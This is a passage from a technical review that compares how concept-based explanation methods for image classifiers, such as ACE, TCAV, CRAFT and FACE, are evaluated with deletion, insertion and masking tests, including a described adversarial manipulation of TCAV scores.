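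They repeated the test with larger networks, EfficientNet-B3 and ResNet50, on photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. One version of each network learned to recognise the object and the other the scene, so every concept was relevant to one version and irrelevant to the other. An irrelevant concept should have a TCAV score of about 0.5, but the scores were usually close to 0 or 1 and could flip from one to the other when the researchers retrained the concept activation vector on a new sample of pictures. ICS gave irrelevant concepts values near 0.

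This can happen because a network is often close to linear near the output, with a class score of $h = w \cdot a + b$. The gradient is then $w$ for every picture, so the sensitivity $w \cdot v_C$ is also always the same, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. An irrelevant concept's vector should be at a right angle to $w$, but it will almost never be exactly so. A sensitivity of 0.001 gives a score of 1, and a sensitivity of −0.001 gives a score of 0.

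ACE's usual layer in Inception-V3 is a few steps before the output, so its scores can fall between 0 and 1. But Posada-Moreno and colleagues scored concepts at the dense layer just before the final output. An average score of 0.61 there probably means that about 61% of the repetitions were positive, and is a poor measure of the share of pictures in which the concept helps.

Schrouff and colleagues also looked at basketball, the class in which ACE had ranked jerseys above the ball. In the last layer of an EfficientNet, ball, jersey, floor and hoop all had a TCAV score of 1, so TCAV couldn't rank them. ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and the jersey. They used a different network and hand-picked concepts, so their result doesn't refute ACE's. But it supports the suspicion that jerseys came first for Inception-V3 because they help consistently, even if they don't help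 the most.

The same experiment included concepts for the players' perceived race and gender. Their TCAV scores were 0.91 and 0.85, but their ICS scores were indistinguishable from chance. The researchers warn that the ICS result doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

### Changing the score without changing the network

TCAV scores also depend on the pictures that define the concept. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, exploited this by altering example pictures so slightly that a person would hardly notice. No pixel changed by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. They chose the changes to move the examples' activations towards those of unrelated pictures:

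$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \big\| f_l(x_i + \delta) - \mu \big\|$$

Here $x_i$ is an example of the concept, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is the average activation of the unrelated pictures.

After this attack on pictures of stripes, stripes no longer seemed to matter for zebras. By aiming at honeycomb patterns instead, Brown and Kvinge made corgis and dumbbells look important for the class "honeycomb". The network and its predictions for normal photographs stayed the same. Changes designed for one network also hid the importance of stripes in two others, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need access to the model.

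The experiments used a version of TCAV that averages the size of the effect, so this weakness doesn't come from ignoring size. The attack was stronger for some layers and classes than for others. To attack ACE, someone would have to alter the class pictures that it cuts up, which Brown and Kvinge didn't test. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such carefully designed changes. Still, the attack shows that a concept activation vector describes a particular set of pictures and may not describe what a person sees in them.

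### Mixtures instead of clusters

Zhang and colleagues developed invertible concept-based explanations (ICE) to fix several of ACE's problems at once. ICE runs complete pictures through the network, with no cutting, enlarging or padding. It writes a late layer's activations at each position in each picture as one row of a table *V*, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is as close to *V* as possible:

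$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0} \lVert V - SP \rVert_F$$

Each row of *P* is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space. Each row of *S* gives the amount of each concept at one position. The method is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) because no number in either table may be negative. Concepts can therefore only add to each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts.

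Suppose "ear" is the direction (2, 1), "fur" is (0, 1), and a position in a picture of a dog has the activations (4, 3). NMF can describe the position as two units of ear and one of fur, since 2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 3). K-means would have to assign it to one or the other. We can also feed the product *SP* back into the network to check directly how much the explanation has lost.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with other methods in a study of 157 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a picture with one highlighted concept and had to choose the matching concept from five sets of examples, all from the same class. The table shows how often they chose correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. PCA (principal component analysis) is a common method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

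| Network and pictures | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did best each time, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. People's descriptions of the concepts were about equally consistent for the two methods. The k-means condition also differed from ACE because the researchers clustered the activations of whole images, assuming the results would be similar to clustering segments. The study is decent evidence that people can recognise NMF's concepts, but it doesn't show that these concepts are clearer than ACE's.

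### CRAFT and a direct comparison with ACE

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) also uses NMF, but on rectangular crops of the pictures. It still enlarges the crops, but it doesn't need grey padding, and many networks were trained on enlarged crops. Fel, Picard and colleagues average the activations of each crop over all positions, so the result doesn't depend on where something appears in the crop.

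They object that ICE would treat grass at the top and grass at the bottom of a picture as different concepts. This doesn't follow from ICE's equation, because ICE puts all positions into the same table and ignores where each row comes from. ICE could separate the two only if the network's own activations for grass varied with position.

When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. In an intruder task, this raised non-experts' accuracy from 61% to 67%. For experts, the increase from 70% to 75% was not statistically significant.

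CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how the class score *Y* varies. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index, a measure from statistics:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all concepts except } i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the average variation that remains when all the other concepts are fixed. In the saturated example with the wheel and the logo, each has an index of 0.6, while asphalt has 0. The two add up to more than 1 because each index includes their interaction. Both backups therefore get a positive score, whereas TCAV gave them 0. But the index has no sign, so a concept that strongly lowers the class score looks as important as one that strongly raises it.

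Fel, Picard and colleagues compared CRAFT with ACE by testing how well each helped people predict a network's decisions. Participants studied some pictures with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions for new pictures. The utility score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who received no explanation, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

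| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with maps of where the concepts are | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Six heatmap methods | 1.06 to 1.34 | 1.05 to 1.13 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

ACE helped people in the first two tasks, though less than CRAFT did, but in the third they did worse with it than with no explanation. It was also no better overall than the heatmaps it was supposed to improve on. It ranked in the middle of them for huskies and wolves, tied with the worst for leaves and came last for foxes.

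CRAFT's developers ran this comparison themselves. CRAFT differs from ACE in its choice of pictures, its crops, its factorisation and its measure of importance, and the comparison doesn't show which of these changes caused the difference in results. Part of ACE's problem may be that it describes only whole classes. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label pictures as zebras. Participants were right 69% of the time without an explanation, 65% with class-level concept scores, and 82% when they also had scores for each picture. Many of the 40 pictures in the study were unusual, and general facts about zebras are less useful for such pictures.

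### ACE as a special case

Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that ACE, ICE and CRAFT solve versions of the same problem, which mathematicians call dictionary learning. Given a table of activations *A*, the aim is to find a dictionary of concepts *V* and a table of amounts *U* that together reproduce it:

$$\min_{U, V} \lVert A - UV^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

The methods differ in what they allow *U* and *V* to contain:

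- **K-means (ACE):** each row of *U* has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each input has exactly one concept.
- **PCA:** the concepts in *V* must be at right angles to each other.
- **NMF (ICE and CRAFT):** neither table may contain negative numbers.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** a neural network calculates *U*, and only a few entries in each row may differ from zero.

This makes it possible to measure the error that ACE's clustering introduces. In the last layer of ResNet50, the relative error in reproducing the activations was 0.66 for k-means, 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for PCA. K-means gives the simplest description, with one concept per input, and its reconstructions stay close to real activations because they are averages of them. NMF was a compromise, with a smaller error than k-means and much better stability than PCA. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* instead represents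 a concept as a space with several dimensions, which allows more variation than a single direction.

The same framework applies to importance. At the layer before the output, a concept's contribution to the class score is the amount present in the picture multiplied by its effect per unit. TCAV uses only the sign of the effect per unit. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that several methods that use both factors, including integrated gradients, give the best possible order for adding or removing concepts at this layer. The proof relies on the class score being a simple sum there, so it doesn't cover ACE's usual layer.

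They also suggest separating how often a concept is the most important one in a picture from how often the network is right when it is. A single importance score mixes the two. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. "A pile of round, yellow objects" was much less reliable. The network was right in only 40% of the pictures where that concept was most important.

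The third NeurIPS reviewer had already pointed out ACE's link to dictionary learning in 2019. The authors replied that methods other than clustering, such as sparse coding, might reduce the need to segment images. Sparse coding describes each input as a mixture of a few dictionary entries, and sparse autoencoders are a more recent way to do this.

The newer methods remove the segments and the forced choice of one concept, but their results still depend partly on the procedure. Users choose how many concepts to look for, and CRAFT's experiments used 25, the same number as ACE. NMF can also have different solutions for the same activations. Fel, Picard and colleagues report little variation between runs but acknowledge that nothing guarantees a unique solution.

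## How do later methods compare with ACE on these tests?

Ghorbani and colleagues compared ACE's ranking only with a random order and with its own reverse. Several researchers who later developed rival methods used the deletion test as a benchmark, rating a method higher the faster accuracy falls as its top concepts are removed. ACE usually does worse than the newer methods in these comparisons. But the researchers also changed what they removed, what they replaced it with and what they measured, so scores from different studies can't be compared.

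### New rules for the same test

In 2020, Weibin Wu and colleagues applied the deletion test to a new way of scoring concepts. According to *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, their method relies on concepts that ACE has found. It hides individual neurons to measure each one's relevance, then uses a concept classifier to convert the results into importance scores for the concepts. The method can improve ACE's ranking of concepts but not the list itself.

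Methods that find their own concepts are harder to compare with ACE, because the concepts can differ in number and size. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* and MCD therefore measure how much of the picture has been removed instead of counting concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, remove concepts from a layer's activations rather than from the picture, as does *FACE*.

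*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) test networks that are built to predict from concepts.

| Study | What it changes | What replaces a concept | What sets the order | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SSCCD* | Pixels | Content continued from the surroundings | Effect of removal in that picture | Accuracy by share of pixels removed |
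| *MCD* | Pixels | Content continued from the surroundings | Contribution to the class score in that picture | Accuracy by share of pixels removed |
| Fel, Picard and colleagues | Activations | Nothing (amount set to zero) | Sobol index or TCAV score | Class score |
| *FACE* | Activations | Nothing (amount set to zero) | Sobol index | Accuracy, averaged over all steps |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Activations | Nothing | Exact contribution, derivative or Sobol index | Class score and accuracy |
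| Shi and colleagues | Activations | Nothing removed, amounts raised | No order | Accuracy |

### Measuring area instead of counting concepts

The same three researchers developed SSCCD and MCD, and they argue that a single direction in activation space is too narrow for most concepts. Suppose a red jersey produces the activations (1, 0, 0) and a blue one (0, 1, 0). No single direction is close to both, but both lie in the same plane, as does any mixture such as (3, 1, 0). SSCCD therefore defines a concept as a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or a flat space with more dimensions. When the researchers used PCA to find single directions in basketball pictures, PCA split colourful shirts into several concepts and did not find the ball.

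To find the subspaces, SSCCD takes the activations $\phi_j$ at many positions in many pictures and writes each one as a mixture of as few of the others as possible:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij}\, \phi_i$$

An activation can easily be written as a mixture of others in the same plane, so the large coefficients $c_{ij}$ tend to link members of the same concept. SSCCD groups the activations by these links, then applies PCA to each group to find the directions that span its subspace.

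For the deletion test, the researchers used a ResNet50 and ten ImageNet classes, including police vans, zebras and golden retrievers. They filled the gaps with a 2001 inpainting algorithm that uses the equations of fluid flow to extend the surrounding picture into them. They preferred this to grey patches because the results look more like real photographs.

They also plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. This matters because a method with large concepts removes more of the picture at each step, so it tends to lower accuracy more.

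SSCCD's curve was the steepest in a comparison that included ACE and, as a useful control for the ranking, SSCCD's own concepts in random order. But the comparison with ACE favours SSCCD in one respect. SSCCD ranked the concepts separately for each picture with PredDiff, which measures how the prediction changes when a region is inpainted. The test used the same inpainting algorithm, so it nearly repeated the measurement that had produced the ranking. ACE ranks concepts only once per class, using derivatives.

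The researchers also noticed that ACE's concepts appeared in only some of the new pictures and were much less coherent there than in the training pictures. They suspect that concepts ACE finds in training pictures don't carry over well to others. This observation is based on a visual comparison, so it still needs a proper test.

### Why the insertion test disappeared

Neither the SSCCD researchers nor the MCD researchers used the insertion test. If the most important concept covers 10% of a picture, the first step of the test leaves 90% to fill in. A simple inpainting algorithm can plausibly extend a road across a small gap, but it cannot generate most of a street scene. They decided that without a much better algorithm, the test would mainly measure how the network responds to pictures unlike any it was trained on.

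Deletion has the same problem in its later steps, when little of the original picture is left. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the exact results may depend heavily on the inpainting algorithm, but the ranking of the methods usually doesn't.

Dropping the insertion test also makes the deletion curve harder to interpret, because deletion alone can't distinguish an unimportant concept from an important one that other concepts can replace.

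### When one concept covers the whole object

MCD keeps SSCCD's definition of a concept but works in the last layer before the class scores. There, it can split a picture's activations exactly into one part per concept, plus a remainder that belongs to none of them. With $\phi = \sum_l \phi^l$ and a class's weights *w*, the class score is

$$h = b + \sum_l \phi^l \cdot w$$

where *b* is a constant. Each term $\phi^l \cdot w$ is the contribution of one concept to the score for that picture. In one photograph of a police van, for example, windows and lettering contributed most.

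The deletion test compared MCD with ACE and three other methods on a ResNet50 trained with an improved procedure. The three were MCD with k-means in place of its usual clustering, MCD with its concepts forced to be at right angles to each other, and a version of ICE that uses PCA. Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE or the k-means version. With the last two methods, whose concepts are at right angles, deleting the first concept lowered accuracy, but deleting more hardly changed it.

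In a picture of a golden retriever, these two methods assigned the head and the fur to the same concept. The researchers warn that such a concept could in principle produce the steepest curve of all, because removing a concept that covers the entire dog leaves nothing to recognise. A method could therefore do well on the deletion test with an explanation that only shows the network uses the dog, which is no more informative than a heatmap.

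Plotting accuracy by area reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a dog covers 40% of a picture, the head 10% and the body 30%. A method with one concept for the whole dog has only two points on its curve, such as 100% accuracy with no pixels removed and 0% with 40% removed. The line between them gives 75% accuracy with 10% of the pixels removed, although nobody has tested such a picture.

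A method that separates head and body has a real measurement at that point, and its curve is below the line only if removing the head reduces accuracy to below 75%. If the network can also recognise the dog from its body, accuracy may hardly fall, and the more detailed explanation gets the worse curve. This is realistic because many ImageNet pictures contain backup evidence for the class.

The PCA result is probably weaker evidence about ICE than it seems, because ICE normally uses NMF. NMF doesn't require concepts to be at right angles to each other, and the researchers attribute the whole-object concepts to that requirement.

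To guard against concepts that are too broad, the researchers also counted how many concepts each method needed to cover half of the classifier's weights for a class, by a measure of completeness. MCD needed 4.8 on average, the k-means version 2.7 and PCA 147. The k-means concepts were so broad that the researchers found them hard to tell apart by eye. PCA needed many more concepts than MCD because each of its concepts is a single direction, while MCD's had 44 dimensions on average. In total, MCD used about 210 directions (4.8 × 44), more than PCA.

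### Three reasons for a steep curve

A method can get a steep deletion curve by finding better concepts, ranking them better or making them larger. A comparison can show the effect of one of these only if the other two stay the same. The SSCCD paper raised part of this problem when it called for tests that change either how concepts are discovered or how their importance is scored, but not both.

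| Comparison | Concepts | Ranking rule | Area removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCCD and ACE | Different | Different | Different, but plotted |
| SSCCD's concepts in two orders | Same | Different | Different, but plotted |
| MCD and its k-means version | Different | Same | Different, but plotted |
| CRAFT's concepts in two orders | Same | Different | None |
| FaCT's concepts in several orders | Same | Different | None |
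| FACE, CRAFT and ICE | Different | Probably the same | None |

By this standard, the direct comparisons between ACE and its pixel-based successors are the least informative, because everything differs at once. The comparison between MCD and its k-means version is better evidence for MCD's way of finding concepts. It leaves open only how much worse the k-means version did simply because its concepts were so broad.

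Removing concepts from the activations avoids the question of area and makes the insertion test usable again, because there is no gap in a picture to fill. But it changes the meaning of the test. Setting the amount of "wheel" to zero leaves the wheels in the picture, and other concepts, such as one for the lower half of a van, may still carry information about them. A layer with most of its concepts set to zero may also be just as unusual for the rest of the network as a mostly empty picture.

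### Deletion and insertion inside the network

CRAFT and FACE both use NMF to split the activations *A* into a table of amounts *U* and a table of concepts *W*, with $A \approx UW^{\mathsf T}$. To remove a concept, they set its amounts in *U* to zero, multiply the tables back together and pass the result to the rest of the network.

The approximation can change predictions even before anyone removes a concept. *FACE* took pictures that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with the approximations. With CRAFT's concepts, only 40% of the predictions were still right for the class "train" from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. An explanation that changes so many predictions can't fully account for the original ones, even if it ranks its concepts well.

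FACE's remedy is to penalise changes in the predictions while it looks for concepts:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - UW^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A) \,\Vert\, h(UW^{\mathsf T})\big)$$

Here *h* is the last part of the network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% originally, and 60% and 40% after the approximation, the divergence is about 0.23.

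The deletion score summarises a whole curve in one number. With *r* concepts and an accuracy of $\text{Acc}_k$ after removing the top *k*, it is

$$\text{C-Del} = \frac{1}{r+1} \sum_{k=1}^{r} (\text{Acc}_0 - \text{Acc}_k)$$

The insertion score is the average height of the insertion curve. Higher is better for both scores. If accuracy changed steadily from one end of the curve to the other, both would be 0.5.

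These scores are easier to understand when converted to numbers of concepts. Suppose that every picture is classified correctly with all *r* concepts and wrongly with none, and that the prediction switches only once in between. The average number of concepts that must be removed to destroy the prediction is then (*r* + 1)(1 − C-Del), and the average number that must be added to produce it is *r*(1 − C-Ins) + 0.5, where C-Ins is the insertion score. The table shows the scores for ResNet-34 on 10,000 pictures from ten ImageNet classes, with the approximate numbers of concepts these formulas give when *r* = 25.

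| Method | Insertion score | Deletion score | Concepts to suffice | Concepts to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 8.2 | 12.7 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

*FACE* describes ACE's scores as substantially lower than those of the NMF methods. That is true for insertion, but ACE's deletion score is slightly higher than ICE's. On COCO images, ACE came last on both measures, with 0.502 for insertion and 0.577 for deletion.

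ACE's deletion scores are close to what a steady decline would give, so its ranking may have been no better than chance. The researchers didn't test a random order for comparison, so the experiment can't settle this. It is also unclear how they calculated ACE's scores, because their formula changes the amounts in *U*, and ACE has no such table, only clusters of segments. The result is therefore weak evidence against ACE and somewhat better evidence that FACE outperforms CRAFT.

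It is also uncertain why FACE scored better than CRAFT. On ResNet-34, FACE's deletion score was much higher, but its divergence from the original predictions was only a little lower (0.220 compared with 0.240). The researchers report that a small penalty improves both scores. But in another experiment with 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the divergence was 0.302 for every penalty strength from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and higher for every stronger penalty. They used a strength of 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet when they tested different numbers of concepts.

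The starting values of *U* and *W* made a much larger difference. For the class "golf", replacing random starting values with carefully chosen ones raised FACE's deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. This increase is larger than the gap between any two methods in the table, so details of the optimisation could account for much of a method's lead.

FACE's high scores may also involve a version of the whole-object problem. The researchers used the Gini index to measure how unequally importance was distributed among the concepts. With 25 concepts, the index is 0 if all are equally important, 0.92 if two share all the importance equally and 0.96 if one has all of it. FACE's index was 0.895 on ImageNet and 0.947 on COCO, compared with 0.835 and 0.874 for CRAFT.

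The researchers count this as an advantage because a few dominant concepts are easier to grasp. But a single concept that meant little more than "this is a garbage truck" would also do very well on the Gini index and both tests. FACE could plausibly find such concepts, since it looks for ones that preserve the predictions. Its examples show recognisable patches, such as a rabbit's fur where CRAFT's top concept was the head. However, the researchers did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts, which they list as a limitation.

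### Different rankings of the same concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues ranked the same NMF concepts by Sobol indices and by TCAV scores, using more than 100,000 images. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves for both deletion and insertion, and did so again with three other ways of splitting the activations. Since the concepts were identical, this is good evidence that scoring concepts with TCAV, as ACE does, worsens its results on these tests, regardless of the quality of its clusters.

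The experiment shows that Sobol indices predict the effect of removing a concept better than TCAV scores do. This isn't surprising, because a Sobol index is computed by reducing the amounts of concepts at random, and deletion reduces them to zero, while TCAV considers only tiny changes. TCAV scores might predict the effect of small changes better.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that ranking concepts by their contributions is optimal at the last layer, so there is no need to compare rankings there by experiment. If the class score is a constant plus a sum of contributions, $h = b + g_1 + \dots + g_n$, then removing a set of concepts *D* reduces the score by $\sum_{i \in D} g_i$. Among sets of *k* concepts, the one with the *k* largest contributions therefore reduces the score most. This holds for every *k*, so removing concepts in order from largest contribution to smallest is best at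 every step. For the same reason, adding concepts in that order is best for insertion.

Two methods that rank concepts this way at the last layer can differ only in the concepts they find, so comparing them tests concept discovery alone. But the proof doesn't cover MCD's deletion test. Although MCD ranks concepts by their contributions at the last layer, its test removes pixels, and changing pixels can alter the amounts of all the concepts at once.

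The proof also concerns the class score, not accuracy, and the best order for one isn't always the best for the other. Suppose a network has to decide between basketball and volleyball:

| | Jersey | Hoop | Net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball score | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Volleyball score | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Removing the jersey lowers the basketball score the most, from 8 to 3, but it also lowers the volleyball score to 1, so the prediction is still right. Removing the hoop lowers the basketball score only to 5, but that is below volleyball's 6, so the prediction becomes wrong. The best removal order therefore starts with the jersey when measured by class score and with the hoop when measured by accuracy.

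Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a real case of such shared evidence. Their network misclassified a basketball picture as volleyball, and concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports. ACE can't reveal this because it finds a separate set of concepts for each class.

The FaCT network extends exact contributions to earlier layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, and adds no constant term. For any given picture, several layers in a row are therefore equivalent to a single multiplication, and the class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, and the network makes its prediction from them alone. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

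The test compared three ways of ordering the same fixed set of concepts at each layer for removal: FaCT's exact contributions, the size of the derivative and Sobol indices. It used 400 test pictures from 50 classes. Removing concepts in order of their exact contributions produced the steepest fall in both class score and accuracy, especially in earlier layers.

The comparison put Sobol indices at a disadvantage relative to the other rankings. FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts per layer, compared with 25 in CRAFT's experiments, and estimating Sobol indices for so many required more than 32,000 runs of the network per picture. To keep this manageable, the researchers used only 4 random designs for each estimate, while CRAFT uses 32. Their result shows that Sobol indices are impractical at this scale, but not how well a precise estimate would have done.

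In one of the earlier layers, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every picture. The researchers think they represent the average activations, which the autoencoder needs to reconstruct any input. Such concepts are essential for the prediction but don't help to explain why the model labels one picture a zebra and another a van. When the researchers repeated the test without removing them, the drop disappeared. FaCT's contributions still gave the best ranking, so the always-active concepts weren't the only reason for its success.

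### Networks that predict from named concepts

Shi and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model, a network that first estimates the presence of named concepts and then predicts the class only from these estimates. Because the concepts are named from the start, nobody has to interpret a cluster of patches, but a name may be wrong. Shi and colleagues cite earlier findings that a bottleneck with enough concepts can predict accurately even if its concept weights are random. A set of concepts can therefore be sufficient for the right predictions even if none of them means what its name suggests.

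Their model gives every picture a list *I* of concept amounts and every class name *j* a list $T_j$. It multiplies the two lists concept by concept and, in its standard version, adds up only the five largest products:

$$z_j = e^{\tau} \, \frac{\sum \text{top-5}\,(I \odot T_j)}{\lVert I \rVert \, \lVert T_j \rVert}$$

No amount is negative, and τ is a constant that scales all the scores. The class with the highest $z_j$ is the prediction.

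Shi and colleagues count tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness among their evidence that the highlighted concepts matter for the predictions. The sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted concepts, like insertion, and the comprehensiveness test removes them, like deletion. This model can't fail one form of the sufficiency test. Suppose we keep only the five concepts behind the predicted class and set the rest of the picture's list to zero. The sum for that class stays the same, and the sums for other classes can't rise. The length of *I* changes, but it divides all the scores equally, so the prediction can't change. The design guarantees this result even if the names of the concepts are meaningless.

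Their intervention experiment is more informative because it controls for the names. They increased the amounts of the concepts labelled as present in each test picture. As a control, they shuffled which label went with which concept, while preserving the number of concepts per picture and how often each concept occurred overall.

| Test pictures | No change | Labelled concepts raised | Shuffled concepts raised |
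|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| CUB (birds) | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

Raising the right concepts corrected 41% of the errors on ImageNet and made 2.7% of the correct predictions wrong. Raising the same number of shuffled concepts reduced accuracy slightly on ImageNet and severely on the bird pictures, so the improvement depends on which concepts are raised. None of the deletion tests above has an equivalent control, because deleting concepts in a random order changes when each one disappears but not what it is supposed to mean.

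However, the labels may have revealed the true class of some pictures. For the training pictures, Shi and colleagues used an object detector to look only for concepts on a list written for the picture's true class. In a picture of a barbershop, for example, it would look for things typical of barbershops, but not for things typical only of bakeries. If they labelled the test pictures the same way, raising the labelled concepts would favour the right class even when the detector was mistaken about what was visible. Shuffling the labels would remove this advantage too.

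## Does removing a concept from an image show that the model relied on it?

Suppose a network recognises a police van but predicts "ambulance" after someone covers the logo with grey. This change shows that the network relied on the logo only if the logo's absence alone caused it. The insertion test depends on a similar assumption about the concepts it leaves visible.

Covering part of an image changes several things at once. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) that the original content disappears, a new colour replaces it, and the shape of the covered area may itself affect the network's output. The edit can also damage neighbouring concepts. A test of whether the model relied on a concept should measure only the effect of the missing content.

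### The infill adds evidence

Dabkowski and Gal warned that every way of removing part of a picture introduces new evidence. If someone covers an object with plain green, the network may treat the green as grass and raise its score for animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. It could likewise treat the grey that ACE uses as asphalt.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that when they blacked out parts of pictures of prairie grouse, ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse". It also mistook bee-eaters for kites or vultures. The black infill had outweighed the evidence in the visible part of these pictures, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that that part contained little of it.

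The colour of the infill can even determine the explanation. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this with LIME, a method that hides parts of a picture in many combinations to estimate how much each part matters. They used LIME to explain the same ResNet-50 predictions with eight infill colours. The parts ranked highest with different colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen parts would.

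Blurring avoids adding a foreign colour to the image but may leave the evidence in place, since a blurred seashore still looks like a seashore. When Dabkowski and Gal trained their masking network, they used blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that the network couldn't adapt to one kind of infill.

They also found a mask that made almost invisible changes to a photograph of a tabby cat, yet stopped the classifier from recognising it. This risk is smaller for ACE because it covers segments in a fixed order, whereas such masks come from a search for whatever changes the prediction. ACE's infill can still distort the prediction, but only by chance.

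### Pictures unlike the training data

Image classifiers normally learn from complete photographs, so their predictions for pictures with large holes may be poor evidence of how they usually behave. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But new copies of the network, trained on pictures with the same kind of damage, reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there and the original network couldn't use it.

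Jain and colleagues hid square patches instead of single pixels. As they blacked out more patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once they had hidden a quarter of the image, its predictions had little to do with the original content.

This can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 by removing the image parts that four explanations ranked highest: one of the ResNet-50 itself, one of a second ResNet-50, one of a different type of network, and one chosen at random. All four sets of removals changed the tested network's predictions at about the same rate.

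The problem seems less severe for segments like ACE's. Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out parts of ImageNet pictures in different orders, using importance maps from another dataset. The table shows the average height of the accuracy curve, so a lower number means accuracy fell faster.

| Parts hidden first | Squares of 16 × 16 pixels | SLIC segments |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.374 | 0.234 |
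| Random | 0.240 | 0.418 |
| Least important | 0.621 | 0.702 |

With squares, hiding parts at random did more damage than hiding the most important ones. The researchers' explanation is that scattered squares look like a crossword, while important parts tend to be next to each other. With SLIC segments, hiding the most important parts did more damage, as expected. Some of that difference may come from area, because the researchers added up the importance of all the pixels in a segment, which favours large segments. Still, a useful ranking can evidently show up even when the hidden parts are filled with grey.

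The insertion test starts with most of the picture hidden, so its images are stranger than the deletion test's, at least at first. Grobrügge and colleagues found insertion harder for this reason. With ResNet50, they found that ACE's ranking was close to random on insertion, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues had recovered about 80% of Inception-V3's accuracy with five concepts. The networks and test details differed, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

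However, an insertion result can still be reliable when the picture looks strange. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, searched for both sufficient and destroying regions and found more artefacts in the destroying ones. They suspect this is because many changes can raise the score of any one of the 999 wrong classes, but few can raise the score of the right class by accident.

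A model can easily misclassify a picture just because it is unfamiliar, which tends to make deleted concepts look important and inserted ones look insufficient. Unfamiliarity is much less likely to make the model choose the correct class out of 1,000. A correct prediction from a few visible concepts is therefore better evidence than an error after their removal, unless something else in the picture reveals the class.

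### The outline of the hole

The shape of the covered area can reveal the class. If someone carefully blacks out a pair of sunglasses, the picture still contains a black shape that looks like sunglasses.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the shape of the removed area can reveal about a picture's class. They used heatmaps to choose which pixels to remove from the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They then trained a network on the masks alone, which show where the removed pixels were but none of the picture's colours. It predicted the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

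They describe the leak with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If *x'* is the edited picture, *M* the mask and *C* the class, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

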